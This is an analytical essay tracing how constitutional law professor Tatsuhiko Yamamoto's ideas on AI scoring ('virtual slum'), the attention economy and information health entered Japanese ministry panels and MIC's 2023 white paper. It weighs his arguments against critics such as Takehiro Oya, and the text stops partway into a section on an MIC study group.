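# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto's Influence on Japanese AI and Information Policy

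## Yamamoto, the Constitution and how ideas enter Japanese policy

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto is a professor of constitutional law at Keio University in Tokyo and a regular member of the expert panels that advise Japanese ministries on data, platforms and online information. Yamamoto's public work has brought three terms into use in Japan. The *virtual slum* is Yamamoto's name for people whom AI scoring repeatedly shuts out of jobs, loans and services without explanation. The *attention economy*, an older term that Yamamoto helped popularise in Japan as an object of criticism, is a business model in which companies capture users' scarce attention and time and sell both, mainly to advertisers. *Information health* (jōhōteki kenkō), which Yamamoto and the University of Tokyo engineering professor Fujio Toriumi set out in a Joint Statement in 2022 and later revised, is the idea that people should be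 able to keep a good "diet" of information.

The spread of these terms matters because the way officials name a problem partly determines how they try to fix it. Officials who see false posts as the problem with social media would naturally turn to fact-checking and deletion, while those who blame a business model that earns money from clicks might also look at advertising and recommendation systems. Japanese ministries publish many of their panels' documents, so a reader can often trace a phrase from a professor's slides towards a regulation. It is harder to credit one scholar with the result, because others were working on the same problems, sometimes on the same panels.

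### Posts and panels

Yamamoto is a professor in Keio University's Law School, according to the university's database, which also lists contributions to a 2025 book series, *Monsterizing Platform Power and Law*. A Science Council of Japan speaker's profile lists Yamamoto's main books as *AI and the Constitution* (2018), a collection Yamamoto edited; *The Paradox of "Hyper-Individualism"*; and *The Dilemma of the Attention Economy* (2024). The newer work moves towards free speech. In *Manipulation and Speech*, Yamamoto (2026) considers whether the output of an AI recommendation system has any constitutional value as "speech".

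Yamamoto is also one of four co-directors of the Keio University X Dignity Center, which studies what human dignity means as the boundary between people and machines blurs. It began as a start-up centre in mid-2024, and Keio University's *X Dignity Center* (2026) gives its present term as April 2026 to March 2029. Explaining the centre's origins in *The Intersection of Science, Technology, and Humanities in Universities*, Yamamoto (2024) complained that scientists had often invited a lawyer into joint projects only to check compliance with the data protection act, and almost never to discuss what the research was for. He runs the centre's unit on norms and institutions, whose subjects include a healthy information space and the legal response to the attention economy. The first advisory board included the president of the Yomiuri newspaper group and the chairman of the telecoms company NTT.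 Seiji Nagai, an executive vice president of the advertising company Dentsu, also has a seat. Yamamoto's vocabulary can therefore reach large companies without going through the ministries.

Yamamoto's many government posts differ in weight. On data policy, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Member List of the Study Group on Cross-Border Data Transfer* and the Digital Agency and trade ministry's *Member List of the International Data Governance Study Group* (2024) both list Yamamoto as chair. The Digital Agency's *International Data Governance Advisory Committee Member List* (2026) shows that by March 2026 Yamamoto was an ordinary member of a higher-level body, which the digital minister chairs and which includes the heads of Mazda and MUFG Bank. Yamamoto is also one of ten members of the Consumer Commission, a Cabinet Office body whose 2023 and 2025 member lists cover its eighth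 and ninth terms. The commission's *Member List of the Expert Panel on Digital Technologies That Empower Consumers* (2024) lists Yamamoto as an observer in April 2024 and Toriumi as a full member.

Platform policy, though, belongs mostly to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), where Yamamoto chairs the study group on digital literacy. In 2023–24, MIC also ran a study group on the "soundness of information distribution", the government's term for a well-functioning online information space. The constitutional lawyer George Shishido chaired it and Yamamoto was acting chair, according to the attendance list in MIC's *Study Group on Ensuring the Soundness of Information Distribution in Digital Space, Seventh Meeting* (2024). Yamamoto also headed the working group beneath it, as shown in MIC's minutes of the working group's fourteenth meeting (2024). Shishido and Yamamoto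 were again chair and acting chair of the successor panel, which first met on 10 October 2024, according to MIC's *Study Group on Addressing Issues of Information Distribution in Digital Space, First Meeting* (2024).

Outside government, Yamamoto chaired an expert panel on democracy in the digital age from January 2021 to March 2024. Z Holdings (now LY Corporation), which runs Yahoo! Japan and the messaging app LINE, set up the panel. LY Corporation published the panel's conclusions as *Expert Panel on Democracy in the Digital Age, Final Report* (2024).

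### Respect for the individual and the power of companies

Almost all of Yamamoto's argument is based on Article 13 of Japan's postwar Constitution. In the English text of UN Women's *Constitution of Japan 1946*, the article opens with "All of the people shall be respected as individuals" and then makes life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness the supreme consideration in legislation and government, within the limits of the public welfare. In *Director Makoto Ito's Message*, Ito gives the usual understanding that each citizen is a single, irreplaceable person and that the Constitution treats this as its highest value.

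*Public Law for Keeping Efficiency and Economic Rationality "Moderately" in Check* (Yokota, 2019), a review of *AI and the Constitution*, describes how Yamamoto divides Article 13's principle of respect for the individual into four layers. The first is human dignity, the precondition for the rest. The second is respect for the individual in a narrow sense, meaning freedom from control by the group. The third is autonomy, the freedom to design one's own life without taking orders from anyone. The fourth is diversity, which results when the other three are in place. Yamamoto places the core of Article 13 in the second and third layers.

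Profiling, the use of a person's data to predict traits or behaviour, conflicts with both. A model matches an applicant to a segment, a group of people who share certain attributes, and attributes the group's average behaviour to the applicant. Yamamoto holds that a person cannot be reduced to a set of attributes, however many the model uses. More data would bring the prediction closer to the person but would raise other problems. On these, *Is an AI Society in Harmony with the Constitution Possible?*, Yamamoto's slide deck for MIC, draws on two Supreme Court cases. In 1994 the court recognised an interest in not having one's rehabilitation obstructed, from which Yamamoto tentatively derives a freedom to start life over. In 2013 it struck down an inheritance rule because the law may not disadvantage a child for something the child could neither choose nor correct. A score that uses genetic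 data or an old conviction could violate these principles even if it is accurate and actuarially fair.

In the conversation published as *Transcending the Dilemma of "Growth" and "Dignity"* (Yamamoto and Nagai 2026), Nagai points out an obvious weakness in autonomy: people cannot sort through today's flood of information themselves, and following an algorithm may spare them mistakes. Yamamoto accepts this as a practical matter but keeps self-determination as a principle, for two reasons. First, handing a decision to an algorithm is legitimate only if the person chose to hand it over, and without that requirement nobody would have grounds to resist an algorithm that decides in the name of "societal optimization". Second, devices send out data even from a locked bedroom, so people can now have a private sphere only by deciding who gets which data.

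Article 13 addresses legislators and officials, and UN Women's database lists it under the obligations of the state. It does not by itself bind employers, banks or social networks. Yamamoto complains that Japanese people think of their Constitution as a document about Article 9 (the renunciation of war) and restraining government. In the passage that Yokota cites, Yamamoto argues that the Constitution also obliges the state to act so that constitutional principles hold in the market. Ordinary statutes, which give the Constitution concrete form, then bind companies.

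Yamamoto, for example, uses the Constitution to interpret Japan's data protection act. The act requires consent before a business acquires sensitive information such as a medical history, but a company can get round this rule by inferring the same information from harmless data. Yamamoto would count a sufficiently convincing inference as an acquisition, so the company would need consent. Its duty to get consent would still come from the act, not directly from the Constitution.

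This route avoids, but does not quite settle, an old dispute among Japanese constitutional lawyers over whether constitutional rights have any effect between private parties. Koyama (2005), *The Effect of Fundamental Rights between Private Parties, Revisited*, describes how the prevailing view and the courts settled on indirect application, in which judges read constitutional values into the general clauses of private law. The article itself develops the theory that the state has a duty to protect one private party's rights against another. Kazuyuki Takahashi rejects the whole approach. Takahashi (2018), *"Constitutional Human Rights" Do Not Work between Private Persons*, a translation of a 2003 article, argues that constitutions in other countries normally have no such effect, and that Japan would need good reasons to adopt the exceptions, which are strongly German in character.

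Takahashi's objection has less force against a statute than against a judge who applies Article 13 to a contract, because nobody doubts that parliament may regulate companies. The remaining dispute is whether the Constitution "obliges" it to do so. If the Constitution merely permits a law on profiling or recommendation systems, whether to pass one is a matter of ordinary politics, and a platform's own freedoms weigh against it, whereas if the Constitution demands such a law, a government that does nothing is already at fault. Yamamoto needs to show that the Constitution demands the law, which is harder than showing that it permits one.

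When Yokota took the book to a research group of political scientists and administrative lawyers, some objected that its ideals of a public sphere and a free market of ideas came largely from American debates and had never described Japan. Yokota found this the most troubling criticism of the evening, but concluded that arguments about values would matter more as AI spread, since people would still have to decide what to do with a model's output. Yamamoto has since gone further, calling in *Constitutional Law, "Faith", and Science* for a "Constitution for Technology" through which the public would monitor and regulate the power of the largest technology companies.

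### How a term travels from slides to law

A study group is a panel of outside experts that a ministry convenes. It makes no rules, but its report often comes before guidelines or a bill. MIC's *Terms of Reference of the Study Group on Improving Literacy for ICT Use* illustrate how such a group works. The group formally belongs to a senior official in the minister's secretariat, and a section of the ministry handles its administration. The chair calls and runs the meetings and may add members, invite outsiders to give their views, and set up working groups. Meetings are open in principle, and the ministry posts papers and summary minutes on its website. Google, Meta, TikTok, X and other companies attend as observers.

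Experts typically introduce new terms in their own papers. For example, the first heading in Yamamoto's MIC slides is "virtual slum and respect for the individual". Members may also submit short written statements, as they did for the soundness study group in November 2023. In Ema, Mori and Yamamoto (2023), *Papers Submitted by Members*, Arisa Ema discusses the group's subject under two headings, current problems and the meaning of "soundness".

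Discussion follows, and the minutes name the speaker of each remark. They need careful reading here because the soundness study group had a second Yamamoto, Kento Yamamoto of the University of Kitakyushu. In the minutes, one character of the given name distinguishes the two.

Next the ministry's staff, acting as secretariat, condense the discussion. MIC's *Main Opinions from Members So Far, Meetings 1 to 5* (2024) sorts remarks by theme, with the member's name and the meeting number beside each. The secretariat warned on the first page that it had arranged the material for convenience and might change both content and structure. This stage matters because officials choose which phrases become headings and which to leave out. It is also often the last stage at which members are named beside their ideas. The draft report is issued as the work of the whole panel, and from then on readers can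 trace a phrase to its source only if there is a footnote.

The public may then comment on the draft. The Japan Association of New Economy, an industry body that had been an observer of the soundness study group, did so on 20 August 2024. Its *Opinion on the Draft Report of the Study Group on Ensuring the Soundness of Information Distribution in Digital Space* (2024) objected that the draft did not clearly define the "soundness" in the panel's own title and that it lumped digital advertising together with false information. The final report follows, and its language may be reused in a white paper, the ministry's yearly survey of its field.

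Guidelines and law are the last stage. In 2025 the successor panel's draft interim report contained a guideline under which MIC would monitor how large platforms screen and remove fraudulent advertisements. In its comments on that draft, the association (2025) asked whether the guideline covered all nine companies that then fell under the new platform law or only the five social media operators that had appeared at a hearing. An ordinance under the same law contains a detail that can be traced, which is rare. It gives large platforms seven days to notify a person who has asked for the removal of a post. The association (2025) inferred that the figure came from an earlier MIC study group, which had recommended "about one week" after a survey in which more than 80 per cent of respondents would not accept waiting longer for a response. The association thought this too weak a basis for a legal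 deadline. Even this link is an industry body's inference, and it concerns a number, which is far easier to trace than an idea.

### Four tests of influence

When a government or company text uses a phrase that Yamamoto used earlier, that is a reason to investigate whether he influenced it, especially if the phrase is unusual. Two people are unlikely to come up with "virtual slum" independently. "Attention economy" was in international use long before any Japanese panel adopted it, so the phrase alone is very weak evidence of his influence. A match in the specific argument around it would be stronger evidence.

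An explicit citation, such as a footnote to Yamamoto's book or to slides under Yamamoto's name, is the best available evidence of influence. It shows that the drafters knew the source and chose to credit it, though they might have written the same policy without it. A missing citation is only weak evidence against influence, because panel reports often leave out names.

Membership of the panel gave Tatsuhiko Yamamoto the opportunity to introduce an idea, and a chair has more opportunity than an observer. But other members had written on the same questions, including Kento Yamamoto, the constitutional scholar Masahiro Sogabe and the media lawyer Eijirō Mizutani, who were among the seven members at the working group meeting of 12 April 2024.

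Checking whether another source explains the wording equally well does the most to reduce large claims of influence. The view that the state should do more than refrain from interfering with the media is at least fifty years old in Japan. Kento Yamamoto (2026), in *A Sketch Map of State Intervention in the Information Space*, quotes Nobuyoshi Ashibe arguing in 1974 that citizens' right to suitable information also urgently needed protection, and Sogabe calling more recently for a fundamental rethink of the state's role. The view that companies can hold power of a constitutional kind also has a separate source in "digital constitutionalism", a body of work that would govern digital space by constitutional values. Kento Yamamoto (2023), in *The EU's AI Bill and Digital Constitutionalism*, found such thinking widespread among the experts who advised the European Commission on AI, and Kento Yamamoto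 (2023), in *Digital Constitutionalism and Constitutional Studies*, brought the debate to Japanese constitutional lawyers. The language of a ministry text that treats platforms as holders of power could come from any of these sources.

The tests give conflicting results for LY Corporation's final report, which describes online media as caught in a "competition of stimuli". Yamamoto chaired the panel, which put him in a strong position to influence the report, and five months later he described the information space in almost the same words. But the phrase appears in the summary of a guest lecture by Mizutani, who had also written the chapter on democracy in *AI and the Constitution*. Either scholar may have taken it from the other, or both may have found it in their shared reading. Without a citation, similar wording between close colleagues does not count as documented influence.

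## Virtual slum: exclusion by AI scoring

In slides for MIC, Yamamoto explains the virtual slum through the story of X, a final-year student who applies to a telecoms company, Y. Y uses an AI profiling system to predict how well applicants would suit the company, but keeps secret which information the system uses and how much each item counts. Y rejects X. X then learns that the system used much more than the application form, including social media, and starts to wonder whether the rejection was due to an online "friendship" with a civic activist, or a "like" given years earlier to a photograph of a foreign dissident.

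Still set on joining Y, X takes a fast-food job after graduating and applies again the next year. Y rejects X again, as do B and C, two companies that use the same system. X asks Y to disclose how the AI reached its decision, but Y refuses, citing trade secrecy. Not knowing what to improve, X moves between low-paid jobs at employers that do not use AI in hiring.

At 30, after studying business independently, X applies online to bank D for a loan to start a company. D, which uses AI to predict repayment, refuses the loan without giving a reason, so X cannot tell whether the years of low-paid work were the problem. After several more years of this, X discovers that many other people are in the same position and together form a "slum" in virtual space. But contact with them on social media is rumoured to lower a person's score further, so X avoids them. At the end of the story, a health-monitoring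 organisation sends X a message saying that X seems depressed, and X loses the will to live.

A virtual slum is unusual because its residents share a status but do not live in the same neighbourhood, and each has a reason to avoid the others.

### Origins of the term

The undated slides cite *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, so Yamamoto finished them in 2016 or later. The story may date from about the same time. Yokota notes that the job-hunting scenario in *AI and the Constitution* (2018) is identical to one in an earlier chapter by Yamamoto, "AI and 'Respect for the Individual'", in an edited volume on law and AI networks. Yokota dates that volume to 2016, but the legal philosopher Takehiro Oya, also at Keio, dates it to 2017 in the slide deck *The Social Credit System and Digital Leninism* (2018). The scenario is probably the story of X, which would make that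 chapter the earliest traceable source of the term.

Oya's deck is also the first clear sign that the idea had spread beyond Yamamoto. Oya presented it on 18 October 2018 to a research group on communications law under MIC, quoted two of Yamamoto's works by name, and used "Virtual slum?" as a heading. This meets the test of explicit citation, though Oya was a critic.

### How one rejection leads to the next

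The argument behind the story rests on three premises:

1. Companies do not disclose which data went into a score or how they weighted them.
2. Different companies reach the same verdict on the same person, because they use the same system or share the score.
3. Old data continue to count against a person, and the effects of one rejection can become data for the next decision.

Yamamoto concludes that a person with a low score can neither contest it nor work out how to raise it, and so stays excluded.

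Human recruiters do not usually explain their rejections either. According to Yokota, Yamamoto responds in the 2018 book that a recruiter had only limited information, so a rejected applicant could reasonably guess the reason. The applicant cannot do this when a system draws on years of varied data. Staff may not know the reason either, and people tend to trust a computer's output too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The slides compare X's position to a Kafka novel and use the internet scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's phrase "a prison called probability".

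The premise about shared verdicts fails if companies use genuinely different systems. Suppose each of ten companies rejects 80 per cent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, all ten reject about 11 per cent of applicants (0.8^10). If they run the same system on the same data, all ten reject 80 per cent. In the story, B and C reject X because they have the same system as Y, and with other software one of them might well have hired X. But buying from different suppliers is not enough to make decisions independent, because if every supplier's model scores applicants lower for a gap after graduation, the companies will still turn down the same people.

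The loan refusal works differently. Bank D is predicting repayment, not fitness for a telecoms job, and presumably uses another model. If the low-paid work did lower X's score, it was because Y's decision left a mark on X's record that D's system picked up. Yamamoto calls such marks "data stigma" and wants a right to be forgotten that would let people remove some of them. This part of the argument holds even if every company has its own system, but it describes a milder problem, in which a bad start makes later opportunities harder to get without ruling them all out.

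The story is also hypothetical. It shows how exclusion could build up, but Yamamoto does not estimate how many people it has happened to.

### What Yamamoto would change

The remedies in the slides start from a trade-off between accurate prediction and constitutional values. Lawmakers would designate some data that an AI "must not look at", even where it improves the prediction. Yamamoto also suggests "algorithmic affirmative action", adjusting a model so that it does not reproduce old disadvantages. Hiromi Arai, a privacy researcher at RIKEN, described one technical version in a discussion that Yamamoto moderated, published as Keio University's *How to Create a Free and Fair Society Amidst AI Networking* (2019). Designers can limit how much gender affects who passes, and the model then selects the best candidates within that limit.

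Another remedy is due process, which would prevent what Yamamoto calls an "absurd" fall. He draws mainly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in principle bars companies from making important decisions about people by automated means alone. Where it allows exceptions, such as with explicit consent, the person can demand human involvement, state their view and contest the result. Yokota writes that Yamamoto reads these rights as requiring a "centaur" model, in which people and AI make up for each other's weaknesses.

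A ban on certain data would help X only if lawmakers included political friendships or old "likes". Due process would help whatever the cause, because X would at least learn what to dispute, though Y could still prefer someone else. The slides also list a stronger right to privacy, the most awkward of the remedies, and, last, constitutional amendment, with a question mark.

### The credit-score debate of 2019

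In the February 2019 discussion at Keio University, Yamamoto cited an existing service, Sesame Credit, from China's Alibaba group, which rates people on their payment records, assets and friendships. He said high scorers could rent homes without a deposit, while low scorers had trouble getting loans, jobs and plane tickets, and fell into a "negative spiral". His listeners included Fumiaki Kobayashi, a ruling-party lawmaker and former parliamentary vice-minister at MIC, and a senior manager at the electronics company NEC. Kobayashi thought it normal for rules to follow technology, as traffic laws followed cars. Yamamoto replied that ethics, if not law, should develop alongside the technology, because it might be too late otherwise.

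That October, Yamamoto (2019) discussed Japanese scoring services in *The Challenges and Future of Credit Scores*, an article in the journal of Keidanren, the country's main business federation. He covered J.Score, a joint venture of SoftBank and Mizuho Bank, along with Yahoo! Score and LINE Score. He acknowledged that scores based on everyday behaviour could help young people and minorities with no conventional credit history get loans, and could make online transactions between strangers safer.

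Yamamoto objected to LINE's secrecy about its scoring. LINE told users that it used their "usage trends" and their answers to questions, but not the content of their messages, and gave little further detail. Yamamoto accepted that full disclosure was impractical, because algorithms change, companies have intellectual property to protect, and people who know the formula will adjust their behaviour to it. Even so, he saw four dangers. Someone else's activity on a person's account could affect that person's score. People who were unsure what counted might avoid doing anything unusual. The score could reproduce past discrimination if it used biased data, or harmless-looking data that act as a proxy for sex or another sensitive trait. And as more organisations used the scores, low scorers could become stuck in a permanent lower class, the virtual slum.

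The article focuses on a single score used in more and more areas of life, whereas the trouble in the story of X came from several companies using the same hiring system. It also describes the slum as something that "could" form, not one that already existed in Japan.

Yamamoto wrote the article himself, so it shows that Keidanren gave the idea a platform, not that the federation adopted it. Public unease also had other sources. Koguchi (2020), in *The potential for credit scores as a service*, surveyed potential users and found that few knew of such services and that many of those who did not were resistant to them. Respondents cared about giving consent beforehand and having their scores deleted when they left. These findings give companies a reason to offer better terms, but they are not evidence that scores were excluding anyone.

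### Rules on profiling

In the Keidanren article, Yamamoto complained that Japan had principles on AI but no specific rules on credit scores. He mentioned the Rikunabi affair of that summer, in which a job-hunting site had sold employers predictions of how likely individual students were to turn down offers. The closest Japan had to a rule was an August 2019 draft from MIC and the trade ministry on "information banks", businesses that manage people's data on their behalf. Under the draft, an information bank that handled credit scores should explain the risks, account for the data and method behind a score, and consider involving a human. It should also exclude genetic information, and past information that could lead to discrimination, from the calculation.

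Those exclusions closely match Yamamoto's own examples, genetic data and old convictions. He may have influenced the draft, but no documentation shows this. He reported on the draft without claiming a part in it, and anyone drawing up such a list would easily think of both examples.

As of January 2024, no article of the general data protection law mentioned profiling. The privacy scholar Kaori Ishii described the law's treatment of profiling to the soundness study group, according to MIC's minutes of its sixth meeting (2024). Under official guidance, companies should include profiling in their stated purpose if people could not reasonably expect it. One example in the guidance is a business that calculates credit scores from behavioural records and passes them to others. The law also bans improper use of personal information, and discriminatory treatment is an example in the official guidelines.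 Under these rules Y would probably have to tell applicants that it analyses their social media. It would not have to give X the reason for a bad result, which is what matters most to Yamamoto's argument.

At the same meeting, an MIC official presented the draft AI Guidelines for Business, which merged three earlier sets of government guidelines. Under the draft, developers, providers and business users were to watch for bias, and business users were to judge an AI's output themselves rather than leave the decision to it. Yamamoto had taken part in the drafting work on the MIC side, but more than 100 experts took part across the two ministries, and the official also named the G7's Hiroshima AI Process as a source. The official used none of Yamamoto's three terms, and Yamamoto's question that day was about the manipulation of decisions and emotions, not scoring. The presentation does not show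 whether the terms appear in the final Guidelines, the AI Promotion Act of 2025 or the basic plan under that act.

Language about dignity is even weaker evidence of Yamamoto's influence. In its *Report 2017 (Draft)* of June 2017, the Conference toward AI Network Society, MIC's own advisory body on AI, listed "human dignity and individual autonomy" among the basic principles of the society it hoped for. Later officials could have taken the phrase from that report.

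### Oya's case for scoring

*The Social Significance of Personal Credit Scores* (Oya 2019) defends private scoring and was published just as Japanese scoring services were appearing. It does not mention Yamamoto, although it is partly based on the 2018 talk that did. Oya explains in a note that he was saving the theoretical questions for another publication.

Oya first describes life without scores in China, where he says libraries demanded deposits and hospitals asked for large payments in advance because they could not tell who would pay. Honest people had to pay too, and those without savings struggled to see a doctor at all. Justice requires treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently, so for Oya, treating a reliable person as unreliable is discriminatory. A score lets reliable people show that they are reliable. Sesame Credit offered tips for raising a score, such as paying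 utility bills on time, which weakens the claim that low scorers can never find out how to improve. But it did not show how particular facts affected the total.

Oya relies on competition to correct mistakes. A company that hired by blood type or star sign would miss good staff and fall behind its rivals. In the 2018 deck, the note under "Virtual slum?" is about the market economy and the diversity of its participants. If company Y rejects applicant X because of an old "like" unrelated to the job, another company can profit by hiring X.

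This is a good answer when Y's system is wrong. Oya acknowledges that it is much weaker when the prediction is statistically right but unfair. He gives the example of an American bank that treats Black applicants as riskier borrowers. The risk is real, though historical injustice produced it, so competing banks will probably all reach the same decision. Banning the use of race may not be enough, because a postcode can stand in for it. For these cases, Oya would restrict the use of suspect characteristics and have companies prove their neutrality, with outside auditors if necessary. He does not think they need to reveal all their data and methods.

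Both scholars would keep some data out of scores, but they disagree about what a company owes someone like X. An auditor could certify that Y's system had no racial or sexual bias, and X would still not know why Y had said no. Oya can accept that as long as X has somewhere else to go. He also thinks companies may treat people according to their credit even when their low scores are not their fault, such as when disabilities prevent them from earning, and that supporting them is the government's job. He objects that Yamamoto's dignity-based approach forbids too much, burdening a useful private practice because of harms that competition law, anti-discrimination rules and welfare could deal with separately.

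Oya would prohibit scoring by the state, because people cannot switch to a rival state as they can to a rival company, so a national score would follow them everywhere. He recalls Jean Valjean, the released convict in *Les Misérables*, whom every inn turns away because the authorities have sent word ahead. He borrows the term "digital Leninism" from the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann for a system in which the state decides what citizens ought to want and steers them towards it.

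Valjean's situation is very like X's, except that private companies cause X's. Oya recognises this risk, saying that scoring becomes a problem when monopoly or oligopoly removes the variety of judgements. So he and Yamamoto disagree partly about how often competing companies in Japan reject the same people. Neither scholar's 2019 article gives figures for this, so it is hard to check either Oya's confidence in the market or Yamamoto's fear of a slum.

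### Yokota's questions about human judgement

Some members of Yokota's research group wondered whether impersonal processing might be an improvement. Where a statute fixes the conditions for a permit or benefit, an AI could apply them without an official's whims. This repeats the objection that dignity forbids too much. Yokota replied that some circumstances cannot be expressed in numbers, and that officials sometimes have a duty to consider them. When others responded that a better AI could consider them too, Yokota pointed to people who refuse to supply data or who leave few traces. A system that learns from data will tend to overlook these people.

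Yokota's own doubt is instead that the principle decides too little. The GDPR's right against purely automated decisions might exist so that somebody is responsible, because people deserve to be judged by a person, or so that decisions stay understandable. These purposes call for different rules. Having a named manager approve every score would serve the first purpose but would not help X, who needs an explanation. Yokota also notes that many citizens may reject the idea that only humans should judge humans, preferring an AI that looks trustworthy to officials they distrust.

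When a public office buys an AI system, the supplier may be able to explain a result to the official, but the official may still be unable to explain it to the applicant. Yokota calls this a double black box. A right to reasons therefore has to specify who must understand them, and Yamamoto's appeal to respect for the individual does not by itself determine who that is.

### Control over personal data

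The remaining remedy, a stronger right to privacy, has a drawback that Yamamoto himself identifies. Japanese lawyers commonly understand privacy as a right to control information about oneself. But when people use that right to withhold data, AI becomes less accurate, and groups missing from the data may be treated worse as a result. Yamamoto calls this conflict the "privacy dilemma". Yokota repeats an American example from the book, in which a survey of road damage based on smartphone location data under-represented poor districts, where repairs could then go undone.

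Yamamoto proposes separating two stages. Companies may pool data to find general patterns if nobody can identify the individuals, but the right to control applies in full when a company uses a pattern to make a prediction about a particular person. The separation is imperfect, because the more attributes a pool contains, the easier it is to identify someone in it. Yamamoto also looks to measures that would make control less burdensome, such as information banks and a right to move one's data to another company.

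Oya's 2018 deck criticizes the right itself. He treats Yamamoto's claim that a person is more than a set of attributes as a form of egoism, since everyone feels special, but the Constitution protects "all" the people, each of whom can make the same claim. He also distinguishes information about me from information by me and information directed to me, and describes the individual as someone open to what others say about them. The notes are brief, but they suggest that a general right of control would be too broad, since other people have their own interest in what they know and say about us. Oya also proposes answering some discrimination with more data. A company that discriminates because it uses a crude substitute for a trait could measure the trait directly. Yamamoto's objection to using genetic data would rule that out in some cases, even where it produced a fairer result for the person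 concerned.

An alternative would put the duty on companies. At the January 2024 meeting recorded in the MIC minutes, the law scholar Naoto Ikegai raised the American idea of "information fiduciaries", under which a company that holds people's data must not use its position against their interests, much as a doctor or lawyer must not. People would then not need to manage every piece of data themselves. Yamamoto was wary of the idea because he thought it rested on paternalism and, if pushed too far, would move away from self-determination, but he agreed that it deserved discussion. It might still have served X better than control over data would, because X had little practical control over what Y collected, and a duty of loyalty could have applied without X knowing which data to withhold.

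## The critique of the attention economy

In the story of the virtual slum, company Y profiles applicant X to judge X. Social networks and video apps instead profile their users to find out what will keep them looking. Yamamoto objects that this bypasses people's own decisions about where to direct their attention. An official white paper defines the attention economy in almost the same words as he does, though he did not invent the idea.

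### Earlier authors and Yamamoto's addition

In April 2024 slides for the Consumer Commission's panel, Yamamoto traces the attention economy back to the *New York Sun*, which traded in its readers' attention in the 1830s, and then to commercial radio and television. In the late 1960s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon foresaw an economy of scarce attention. Yamamoto credits the phrase "attention economy" to a "Michael Goldberg" in 1997, evidently a slip for Michael Goldhaber.

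Much of the rest comes from the American legal scholar Tim Wu, author of *The Attention Merchants*. Wu argues that Facebook and Google depend on this trade "nearly exclusively", and that companies now compete for every hour of the day, including time people once spent with family and friends. He calls the result a "seizure" of attention without consent and compares users to a captive audience.

Yamamoto's own contribution is mainly constitutional. Lawyers have long defended free speech as a competition of ideas in which the most persuasive should win. Yamamoto argues that when income depends on attention, whatever triggers the quickest reaction wins, so a "competition of stimuli" replaces the competition of ideas. This threatens self-determination, because people no longer direct their own attention, and democracy, which depends on citizens deliberating.

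In his January 2024 slides for MIC, Yamamoto connects the argument to the freedom to know, which the Supreme Court derives from the constitutional guarantee of free expression. The court held in 1989 that people need the chance to encounter varied opinions, and Yamamoto suggests that a personalised feed reduces that chance in practice. But the 1989 case concerned a restriction by the state, a court's refusal to let a spectator take notes, whereas no one stops social media users from looking elsewhere. Yamamoto also appeals to the right to a "wholesome and cultured" life, asking whether reflexive clicking counts as cultured. He conceded at the meeting that this might go too far.

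### From scarce attention to false information

As the amount of information grows, people's time and attention become scarcer relative to it. Platforms attract users with free content and sell their attention to advertisers. Advertisers often pay each time an advertisement appears on a screen, so a platform generally earns more the longer people stay.

To keep users from leaving, the platform profiles them and recommends whatever each of them will probably react to most strongly. Yamamoto relies here on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive and automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. A reflexive click earns as much as a considered one, so a platform has reason to appeal to System 1. Yamamoto's example is TikTok, where users find it hard to stop swiping through an endless stream of short videos that the system picks to suit them.

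His evidence for this step is uneven. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, partly over addictive design, but this began an investigation and did not establish a violation. Another slide repeats the popular claim that people now have a shorter attention span than goldfish, and gives the goldfish's span as seven seconds in one line and nine in the next. The argument does not need this claim, because it relies only on the premises that platforms can measure reactions and that they profit from provoking more of them.

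Recommendation algorithms can also narrow what people see. A *filter bubble* forms when an algorithm shows users what suits their tastes and screens out the rest without their noticing. An *echo chamber* forms when users follow like-minded people and keep hearing their own opinions repeated. Repetition makes a claim feel truer, and people who discuss a subject only with those who agree tend to become more extreme, an effect known as group polarisation. Changing a recommendation system would only partly solve the problem, because users create much of the echo chamber themselves by choosing whom to follow.

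False information spreads easily in these conditions because it is easy to invent and often more startling than the truth. Yamamoto's main Japanese example is X, formerly Twitter, which in July 2023 began sharing advertising income with users whose posts drew at least five million impressions in three months. After the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024, many people blamed these payments for false posts about the disaster, though Yamamoto told MIC's study group that the link still needed checking. He also warns of a "liar's dividend", in which politicians can dismiss accurate reports as fake once people cannot tell true from false.

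### The white paper of 2023

MIC's 2023 white paper brought much of this account into an official text. It explains that, in a society with too much information, people's attention and time become scarce relative to the supply of information, acquire economic value and circulate in an "attention market". The two sentences containing this explanation appear almost word for word in Joint Statement 1.0, which Toriumi and Yamamoto had published in January 2022. The only difference in the Japanese is at the start, where the professors wrote "such a society" and the ministry dropped "such".

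The white paper's footnote to the definition cites a book by Toriumi and Yamamoto on how to deal with digital space. Other sentences in the passage also match the Joint Statement, some with a footnote and some without.

| Passage | Match in wording | Source note in Joint Statement 1.0 | Source note in the white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the attention economy | Identical except for one word | Tim Wu | Toriumi and Yamamoto's book |
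| The attention economy encourages false information | Close | None | Joint Statement 1.0 |
| People inside a filter bubble rarely notice what it excludes | Identical except for a connecting word | None | None |
| Hearing the same opinion repeatedly makes people surer of it | Nearly identical | None | None |
| Filter bubbles and echo chambers may endanger democracy | Close | None | Joint Statement 1.0 |

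This is documented influence by the strictest test, because officials knew the source, credited it, and copied more of it than they credited. Toriumi deserves as much of the credit as Yamamoto, and Wu deserves some too. Toriumi and Yamamoto had cited Wu for the definition, but MIC cited them for it and left Wu out.

MIC also left out a caution about group polarisation. In a note, the Joint Statement calls for careful empirical research on the effect and cites a book that disputes it. MIC reported the claim as something people had pointed out, but cited only the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who supports it. MIC's passage also omits System 1 and System 2, the competition of stimuli and the Constitution. MIC thus adopted the description of the market, which came largely from earlier authors, but left out the constitutional argument, which owes most to Yamamoto.

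On 20 February 2025 Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the lower house, handed out these pages and a newspaper article in its internal affairs committee. Tatsumi, an opposition politician, evidently found the official account useful, but this does not show that the committee accepted it. He labelled the pages as MIC's white paper, and Yamamoto's name appeared only in the footnotes.

### Whack-a-mole and the MIC study group

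When MIC's study group on the soundness of information distribution first met in 2023, Yamamoto, its acting chair, submitted a written opinion. He wrote that acting against one harmful phenomenon after another was like playing whack-a-mole, and that more moles would keep appearing unless someone improved the soil.

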